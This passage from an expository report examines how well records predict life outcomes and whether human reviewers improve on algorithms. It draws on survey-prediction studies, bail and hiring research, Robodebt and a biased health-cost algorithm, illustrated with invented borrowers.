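Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed some of the families to find out what the models had missed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* reports 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. The researchers chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted, and the main interviewer did not know which were which.

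| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes from the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her a stable home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

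Charles moved to the basement after the researchers had collected the last predictors, so the age-nine survey could not have recorded the move. Lola already had her helpers by then, but the researchers had not asked about them. They did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother. She chose the lowest of four options, "not very close", as did children whose relationships were probably much less violent. A fourth child, Bella, did badly after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed.

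Ben's lender doesn't know about circumstances like these. They are easy to find persuasive, but they are explanations after the fact. Other children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and an interviewer who visits a child with a surprising result will usually hear about something that could explain it. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the differences. They also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, since what mattered was different in each family.

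They divide the error of any forecast into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded data and *f*(*X*) the prediction. Then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

The first part is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with the same record. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

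Suppose again that a third of the borrowers with three missed payments resemble Ana, a third Ben and a third Carl, with default risks of 10, 10 and 70 per cent. The lender correctly gives them all a risk of 30 per cent, so its learning error is zero and its irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the lender asked why each borrower had missed the payments, it could use their separate risks, and the error would fall to the average of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.13. Asking would therefore remove 38 per cent of the squared error, none of which a better algorithm could have removed. The other 62 per cent would remain, because even people with a 10 per cent risk sometimes default.

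A lender can therefore reduce learning error by collecting records on more borrowers, but to reduce irreducible error it needs more facts about each one. Those extra facts can increase learning error, as when adding self-employment left Ben's lender with four comparable people. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the Challenge's variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on about 2,000 families.

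### Outcomes that are easier to predict

Six outcomes are too few to support a general claim about lives. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes for the same families. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The researchers have so far used half of the sample and are keeping the rest to check their results, so the figures may change.

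Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The score was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income, all of which change slowly or depend on their earlier values. Complex models added little even for these outcomes. A one-variable model also scored 0.53 for income, and the median gain over one-variable models across all the outcomes was 0.01.

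The low scores in the Challenge may not carry over to lending. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to work better over short periods, or when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the next one. A lender that uses last year's payments to predict this year's has at least the second advantage, and often both. Cantrell and colleagues note that many models in American social services predict outcomes weeks or months ahead, whereas theirs predicted six years ahead. But their models had an easier task in one respect, because they were trained and tested on families from the same period, while a lender has to apply patterns from last year to next year, when the economy may be different.

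A forecast that relies on things staying the same will also tend to be wrong about people whose circumstances have changed, such as Ana, who has a new job.

### Records of whole populations

Perhaps a few thousand families were too few. Denmark and the Netherlands keep registers of the jobs, incomes, benefits and addresses of everyone who lives there, and these are much closer to what this report means by a behavioural record.

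Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, built a model called life2vec from Danish register data on six million people. It treats a life as a sequence of events, as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words, and learns which events tend to follow which. According to *LifeSentence* (2026), a later project of the same kind, life2vec showed that the order of events helps to predict deaths and other outcomes. The length of a person's recorded sequence did not seem to affect the model's performance. *LifeSentence* starts from a ready-made language model, so it needs less data, and reports better results than traditional models on 18 tasks with about 65,000 people.

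Predictions of death have improved, but researchers are still far from being able to predict when a particular person will die. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict individuals' age at death from basic social and demographic facts, and its best model had an R² of 0.013. Most of the predictions fell between 76 and 82, so they barely distinguished people who died early from people who lived long. The study used much less information than life2vec and attempted a harder task.

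A competition in the Netherlands gives a more direct comparison between registers and surveys. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some teams used the registers and could train their models on about four million people. Others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it included questions about health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children.

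The best register model, which used four million detailed files, found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of its picks were right. The best survey model, which used roughly a thousand completed surveys, found 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its picks were right. The competition combined these two percentages into a single score called F1, where 1 is perfect. The register model scored 0.59 and the survey model 0.76. Part of the difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample. After the researchers corrected for that, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But when both models made predictions about the same people, the register model made larger errors.

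A life2vec-style model and a fine-tuned language model, both newer methods, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an established method that combines many decision trees.

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans for children. A model that used those answers alone scored 0.64 on the survey data, and only 38 per cent of the submitted survey models beat it. When the researchers removed the questions about plans from two of the better models, the models' performance dropped substantially, and the other survey questions did not make up for the loss.

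This is good evidence that a person's own account can contain information that even an excellent record lacks. The finding may not hold in settings such as lending, because nobody in the Dutch survey stood to gain by misstating their plans, whereas almost every loan applicant will say they intend to repay.

### Chance or missing data?

A poor forecast might mean that the record lacks something important, or that the outcome depended on luck. Most studies provide no way to tell which. Sivak and colleagues could estimate the role of chance in having children because doctors already know a good deal about it. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intention mattered, and left the month of conception, the survival of the pregnancy and failures of contraception to chance. A model given all three facts about everyone would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey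 data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

Luck in reproduction therefore explains some of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score, but probably less than half of it at the higher estimate. The rest may come from missing facts, weak methods or other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Training on more people would hardly help, since the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68, among people for whom both were available.

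The study also illustrates why accurate prediction would not settle questions about intention. About 17 per cent of Dutch births are unplanned, and birth certificates do not record which ones. Even if a model predicted every birth perfectly, its users might not know which parents had wanted a child. Prediction reveals even less about what people deserve. If a model had predicted Bella's poor grades when she was nine, her school would still not have been entitled to call her lazy at 15.

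### Personality from online behaviour

The studies so far predicted events. Others test whether a record can reveal what someone is like, and their results look stronger. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou and colleagues (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A model inferred the volunteers' personalities from the pages and posts they had "liked" on Facebook. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with their own answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends.

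A correlation of 0.56 looks more impressive than the equivalent R-squared, which is about 0.31. The typical error is still about 83 per cent of what it would be if the model gave everyone the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed before, about 13 in 100 people whom such a model placed in the least conscientious tenth would have above-average scores. Kosinski and colleagues had weaker results in an earlier study, where they predicted the five main personality traits of more than 58,000 Facebook users with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43, according to the review *Toward Psychoinformatics*.

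Both studies used volunteers and Facebook data from more than a decade ago. People now use the site differently, and someone who knew an employer would read their likes might choose them more carefully.

The researchers measured the model's accuracy by how well its judgements matched people's own questionnaire answers, so the correlation shows how well likes can replace those answers, but not whether likes are closer to the truth. As separate evidence on that question, Youyou and colleagues found that the model's judgements predicted some outcomes, including substance use and physical health, better than friends' judgements did, and some outcomes better than the person's own ratings. This is probably the best support in these studies for Ryle's view that an impartial observer can know someone's character better than that person does, though a person's character still does not settle why they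 acted as they did on one occasion.

People's writing may reveal more about them than their clicks. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports this result for essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The researchers add that prediction alone does not explain why the essays are linked to the outcomes, and that people educated today may differ from that generation. An institution that used such a model could rank applicants by their prose without knowing which features of the prose mattered.

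### Simulating a particular person

Researchers can now instruct a language model to answer questions as a particular person would, which is more ambitious than predicting a single outcome. The simulated respondent is sometimes called a digital twin.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a language model take the role of a participant in an opinion survey. The researchers describe the participant using facts such as age, sex, politics, religion, education and income, then tell the model that it is this person and should not speak in generalities. They can also add the participant's answers to earlier questions if they have them.

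A description made only from demographic facts fits everyone who shares them, so the model's reply applies to the whole group, however personal it sounds. The person's earlier answers narrow that group and may include opinions that are unusual for someone of that age and background. An interview can add more, because the person chooses what to mention and can bring up things that no questionnaire covers, such as Lola's neighbour. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds its simulations on interviews for this purpose, and its annotators checked about 32,000 transcript records.

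To measure how much an interview adds, a researcher has to build three simulations of the same person, using demographic facts, a questionnaire and an interview respectively, and compare each simulation's answers with those the person gives later. The researcher should also ask the person the same questions twice, some weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. It would be unfair to expect a simulation to match a person's answers more closely than the person's own second set does.

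Passing this test would show only that a simulation can reproduce what someone says in a survey. A simulated Carl might express admirable views about keeping promises because the real Carl does, but those answers would not show whether the real Carl pays his debts.

For a lender, the greater danger is that a simulation can produce an explanation as easily as an opinion. Suppose the lender gave a language model Ben's payment record and asked it to explain, as Ben, why he had missed three instalments. It might reply that he had lost his job, because that is a common reason. The reply would sound like Ben's own account, but it would come from the same record as the score of 580, and the model would have no basis for answering differently for Ana or Carl. If the lender interviewed Ben first, the simulation could mention the hospital, but the lender would already know about it.

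## Studies comparing records with human judgement

A clerk who telephones Ben can learn about the hospital, which no simulation built from his payment record could reveal. Clerks may still decide no better than the scorecard, because a clerk may forget to ask, or may believe an invented excuse from Carl as well. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared records with human judgement in clinics, courts, firms and welfare offices. In most of these studies, which concern forecasts, researchers examine whether people know relevant things that the record lacks and whether they use that knowledge well.

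### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in a 1954 book. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person considers the evidence and forms a judgement, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as the lender's scorecard combines the evidence. Both methods can use the same evidence, so a psychologist could interview a prisoner, rate his attitude from one to five and enter the rating in a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

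Later reviews also found that statistical models predict better than people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites Meehl's book and reviews from 1989 and 2000 as extensive evidence for this. The 2000 review, by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in at most 16 per cent of the studies. They did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which is a reason to doubt that a conversation with Ben would improve the lender's forecast. An interview can reveal a stay in hospital, but the interviewer may also judge Ben by his handshake and manner of speaking.

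Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Sticking with the formula would be foolish. It has no variable for a broken leg, because few people in the data would have had one, but anyone can see that the injury makes the trip unlikely.

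A broken leg is unusually good evidence, though, because a doctor can confirm it with an X-ray and it makes the outing very unlikely. A clerk's feeling that a borrower sounded evasive has neither advantage. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, and so change more correct conclusions than wrong ones. Ben's hospital stay is closer to the broken leg, because he can prove it with a letter, but it is weaker evidence. In the invented data used earlier, it reduced his risk of default from 30 to 8 per cent.

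### When an override helps

An override is a human decision that differs from what the record-based score recommends. Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 150 of them wrong, and reviewers reverse 80 of the 1,000. Each reversal removes an error if the original decision was wrong and adds one if it was right.

| Reversals that are right | Reversals that are wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
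| 12 | 68 | 150 − 12 + 68 = 206 |
| 30 | 50 | 150 − 30 + 50 = 170 |
| 40 | 40 | 150 − 40 + 40 = 150 |
| 50 | 30 | 150 − 50 + 30 = 130 |

If reviewers reverse *n* decisions and a share *q* of the reversals are right, the number of errors changes by *n*(1 − 2*q*). Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals are right, regardless of how accurate the rule is.

The top row shows the average result if reviewers chose at random which 80 decisions to change, given that 15 per cent of the rule's decisions are wrong. Reviewers who get 30 right find the rule's mistakes two and a half times as often, but they still add 20 errors overall, because they correct 30 and introduce 50. People can therefore know something that the record lacks and still make decisions worse by acting on it.

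The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let *a* be the cost of approving a borrower who will default, and *b* the cost of refusing one who would have repaid. When a clerk approves someone whom the rule refused, the lender saves *b* if the clerk is right and loses *a* if the clerk is wrong. The override is worthwhile on average if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*a*, which means

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a default costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer, a clerk who overturns refusals has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to the 20 per cent cut-off on default risk that Ben's lender used earlier. Borrowers who missed three payments and were in hospital repaid in 92 per cent of cases, so approving them helps the lender. A clerk who approves anyone with a sad story, and chooses no better than chance, will be right in only 70 per cent of cases and lose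 the lender money. For overturning an approval, the threshold is *b* / (*a* + *b*), or 20 per cent.

Whether reversals do more good than harm depends on who decides how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a regulator considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful approval. A clerk who reverses refusals then needs to be right only one time in three to break even. If all 80 reversals in the table were refusals that became approvals, the reviewers who got 30 right would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 50, even though they raised the number of errors. This gain of 10 units would also have to cover the cost of their time.

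### Bail and the missing outcomes

To find out how often overrides are right, researchers need to know what would have happened otherwise, and half of that information is usually missing. Courts see how released defendants behave but never learn what detained defendants would have done, just as a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Data on released defendants can also mislead researchers because judges chose whom to release. Suppose judges detain young defendants who seem agitated in court and release the calm ones. An algorithm trained on those released will predict that young defendants behave well, and will underestimate the risk from the agitated ones.

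Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Because some judges release more people than others, the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with a strict judge's using only observed outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 later miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Researchers can let the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If five of those ten were among the 18, then 13 of the remaining 80 missed court or committed a crime, two fewer than among the strict judge's 80.

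The researchers used simulations to estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The jailing estimate is less certain because it partly depends on defendants whom even lenient judges detained. The study compared an algorithm working alone with judges working alone, so it could not show whether a judge who had seen the algorithm's forecast would improve on it.

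Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and the judge was free to disagree. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look less skilled just because they preferred to release more people.

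On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. These figures depend on an estimate of how much misconduct detained defendants would have committed if released. The researchers made it by comparing misconduct across judges who released different shares of similar defendants, then extending the trend to the people nobody released. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from zero to 98 per cent. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

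The successful judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Unlike another defendant's crime, a defendant's untreated addiction is something like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a fact about the individual that can justify departing from a statistical prediction.

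These judges hardly talked to defendants, so the result does not show that talking to them is useless. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's homelessness or an officer's note about mental illness. The study therefore mostly compares an algorithm that used part of a file with judges who read all of it. Ben's clerk would be in much the same position as these judges if the clerk had a longer printout but no telephone.

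Closer public attention did not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports that just before the vote, judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

### Managers who hire against the test

Employers face a similar choice when they decide whether managers may overrule a test score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, which the median worker left after 99 days. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a better colour.

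After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired workers whose stays were 6 to 7 per cent shorter. The test lengthened workers' stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The researchers could also check some individual exceptions, because managers sometimes hired an applicant they had passed over in an earlier month. When managers had passed over green applicants for a red one, the green applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicant. Yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. When managers had chosen a yellow applicant over a green one, the difference was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

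The data does not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely. Length of stay is also a narrow measure. A manager might prefer a quick worker who leaves early, though the researchers found no sign of such a trade-off at the firms that measured output. The study is good evidence that managers who make many exceptions tend to make poor ones, but weaker evidence about managers who make only a few a year.

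### Testing for information outside the record

People can have real knowledge and still override badly, so researchers need a separate way to detect that knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract or send them home. A standard score estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask about these drugs, which the patient's file may not mention.

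| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Share of those needing care who were admitted | Share of decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The score would be clearly better than the doctors if all errors counted equally. But sending home someone who is bleeding internally is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily, and the doctors missed fewer patients with internal bleeding than either version of the score in the table.

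To look for knowledge outside the nine facts, the researchers paired patients for whom all nine were the same. Suppose that the doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home. If they were relying only on the nine facts, plus whim, exchanging the two decisions would be as likely to correct a mistake as to create one. In symbols, let *X* be the nine facts, *D* the doctor's decision and *Y* whether the patient needed care. A doctor who adds nothing satisfies

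P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *X*).

Among 1,000 pairs of patients identical on the nine facts, swapping the decisions within each pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs, better in 2 and no different in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those facts, a result that lopsided would be as unlikely as 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin. No algorithm limited to the nine facts could have told the patients in each pair apart.

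One weakness is that admission might influence the outcome, because urgent hospital procedures counted as a need for care and only admitted patients could have them. In these hospitals a specialist usually decided on the procedure, rather than the emergency doctor, and the researchers also counted patients who went home and came back within 30 days. These facts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The result also concerns only a short record. An algorithm with access to the patient's full history might have some of the information the doctors had.

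*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the same idea to college advisers. Among students who look alike in the algorithm's data, it tests whether the actions advisers log after meetings are related to students' later grades or continued enrolment. It warns that a clear relationship could mean either that an action changed students' chances or that advisers took it for students whose chances already differed, so it cannot show that the action helped. It therefore recommends also studying how advisers decide. A lender could do this by reading the notes of its clerks' calls to see whether a clerk approved Ben because of his discharge letter or because he was polite.

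### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. Because of a software fault, the tool then showed them some wrong scores. Doing this deliberately would have been unethical, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to study whether the workers would follow a mistaken score.

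The study covered 11,802 referrals. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the marked cases, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

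A "mistaken" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault. Even the correct score could have been wrong about the child. Social workers' later decisions give some support to the hotline workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. But opening a case was also a human judgement, made by people who may have shared the hotline workers' assumptions.

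The workers had heard the call, an advantage the bail judges lacked. They could also look up the correct data, which the fault had not affected, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped. The study is therefore stronger evidence for letting people check the data behind a score than for the value of information outside the record. Ben's clerk could use such access to find out that his payment had gone to the wrong account, but not that he had been in hospital.

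### Whom landlords forgive

*Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat with Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon, examines how landlords respond when applicants try to explain a bad record. It draws on interviews with landlords, executives of tenant-screening companies and others. According to Ari Waldman's review on the website Jotwell, landlords of every size overlooked some blemishes, most readily when they thought an applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something unrelated to being a tenant. One landlord said he might not like drunk driving, but asked how it affected life in his building.

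Many small landlords called the applicant to ask why a payment was late or why a car had been repossessed. If the answer persuaded them, they sometimes forgave even a serious criminal record. Larger landlords worked with screening companies to write exceptions into the software in advance, so they had to imagine the applicant's reasons. They often ignored medical debt, because nearly everyone knows how illness can ruin a family's finances. Some excused student debt on the grounds that the applicant had tried to improve herself and perhaps hadn't yet found the right job.

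An exception in software applies to everyone with the same entry. A small landlord could forgive an eviction that was not the tenant's fault, but a large one using software could not do so without also forgiving the worst tenants, so it forgave no evictions. The software could make exceptions only for categories that were already separate in the data. If a credit report listed medical debt together with other debts, a landlord could not ignore the medical debt.

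Under the large landlords' rules, Ben would do well if his unpaid bills came from the hospital, because the software could recognise them as medical debt. But it could not distinguish his three missed loan instalments from anyone else's. The executives who imagine the excuses are also likely to think first of troubles they or their friends have had, so an applicant with an unfamiliar misfortune may get no exception. A small landlord would at least hear about the misfortune, though eloquent applicants would again have an advantage.

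The interviews show how landlords decide whom to forgive, but not whether the forgiven tenants went on to pay their rent, so they cannot be used to calculate *q*. A landlord who forgives a tenant because she was not at fault may be judging what she deserves more than predicting whether she will pay. A tenant who lost her job through no fault of her own may still be unable to pay.

### Why human oversight often fails

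Seeing a recommendation influences a reviewer's judgement. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed although the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can perhaps expect less blame if the release goes badly. A judge's agreement with an algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who judged independently.

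Many governments rely on human review to make algorithms safe. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Green concludes that the great majority of the evidence is against all three approaches.

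An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff. The agency then asks the same staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. People given this task often defer to the algorithm too much. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Training reduces this deference but does not eliminate it. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

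People also defer too little to algorithms, as most of the bail judges did, so telling them to disagree more often is no solution. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers nearly always agree with an algorithm, the decision may count as solely automated. A lender could satisfy that guidance by making its clerks reverse more decisions, but its decisions would get worse unless enough of the extra reversals were right.

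Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a weak algorithm look acceptable. The agency can praise the algorithm's accuracy when it works and blame the reviewer when it does not. He finds a contradiction in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering his COMPAS score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use scores if they may use them only when the scores make no difference.

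Green's verdict is harsher than some of the evidence supports. He acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many errors, and the later bail study found a minority of judges who improved on the algorithm. Some reasons for human involvement also do not depend on accuracy. But his objection to assuming that a reviewer will correct the record's mistakes is hard to answer. He wants agencies to publish evidence that a proposed form of review works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm in important decisions. He mentions some methods worth testing, such as having reviewers reach a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's.

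To gather such evidence, a lender could count the defaults among borrowers whom its clerks approved despite a failing score. To check the clerks' refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants they refused despite a passing score.

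## What happened in deployed systems

Much of the evidence about systems in use comes from inquiries, audits and newspaper reports. These can show in detail how a record led to an error, but not how often such errors happen, because investigators tend to start where people have complained. They are most useful for working out whether a conversation, better data or a different rule would have prevented the harm.

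### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government pursued current and former welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period of employment and recalculated the benefit for each one.

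Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone with no income gets help when they need it. Suppose, using invented figures, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $150. Ana, the borrower who lost her job, earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly claims the full $600. She then starts a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 but, as the rules allow, gives only the tax year as her period of employment.

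| | Ana's earnings per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| After averaging | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175 | $2,275 |

Ana owes nothing, but on the averaged figures she was overpaid $5,525, and a 10 per cent penalty brings her bill to $6,077.50.

The employer's total was correct, but it did not include when Ana earned the money, and her entitlement depended on that. She had declared her income every fortnight, so the department already had a more detailed record but used a cruder one instead.

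Averaging gives the right total for people with steady earnings. It would also do so for someone whose pay moved between $500 and $900, because the benefit falls at a constant rate over that range. It fails for Ana because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Her earnings in the second half of the year far exceeded the amount that ended her entitlement, and averaging moved the surplus into the months when she had no income. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that many people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to earn a stable income all year. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

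A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the Commission's overview, which also describes how the department had previously checked for overpayments. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the greatest likelihood of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detail. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Recipients now had to disprove debts that were up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

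Failing to respond also counted against people. In the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent made contact. The department wrote to addresses that former recipients might have left years earlier, and it deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income because the figure was right, but the department did not warn them that it would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

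The government announced in 2020 that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. This meant repaying $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off $1.751 billion. These totals measure how widely the department used an unlawful method, but not how many of the debts were false, since some recipients had been overpaid.

A telephone call would have helped Ana, because she could have given the date she started work. It would also have helped if employers had reported pay by the fortnight, or if the department had treated a discrepancy as a reason to make inquiries and not as proof of a debt. Putting staff in charge would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and its officers also used employers' totals to raise debts against people who did not reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face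 support, attention to each person's circumstances before the agency recovers a debt, and the release of rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them.

### Spending as a proxy for need

The Australian department used data with the wrong level of detail. An algorithm common in American hospitals used detailed data, but its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They choose the patients using commercial algorithms that forecast how much each person's care will cost. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher, explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an appealing proxy for health needs because it summarises them efficiently, is included in many data sets and needs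 no cleaning.

Obermeyer and three colleagues studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

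The reason is that hospitals and insurers spend money on the care people receive, which may be less than the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. Let *N* be the cost of all the care someone needs and *a* the share of it they receive. Their spending is then

*C* = *a* × *N*.

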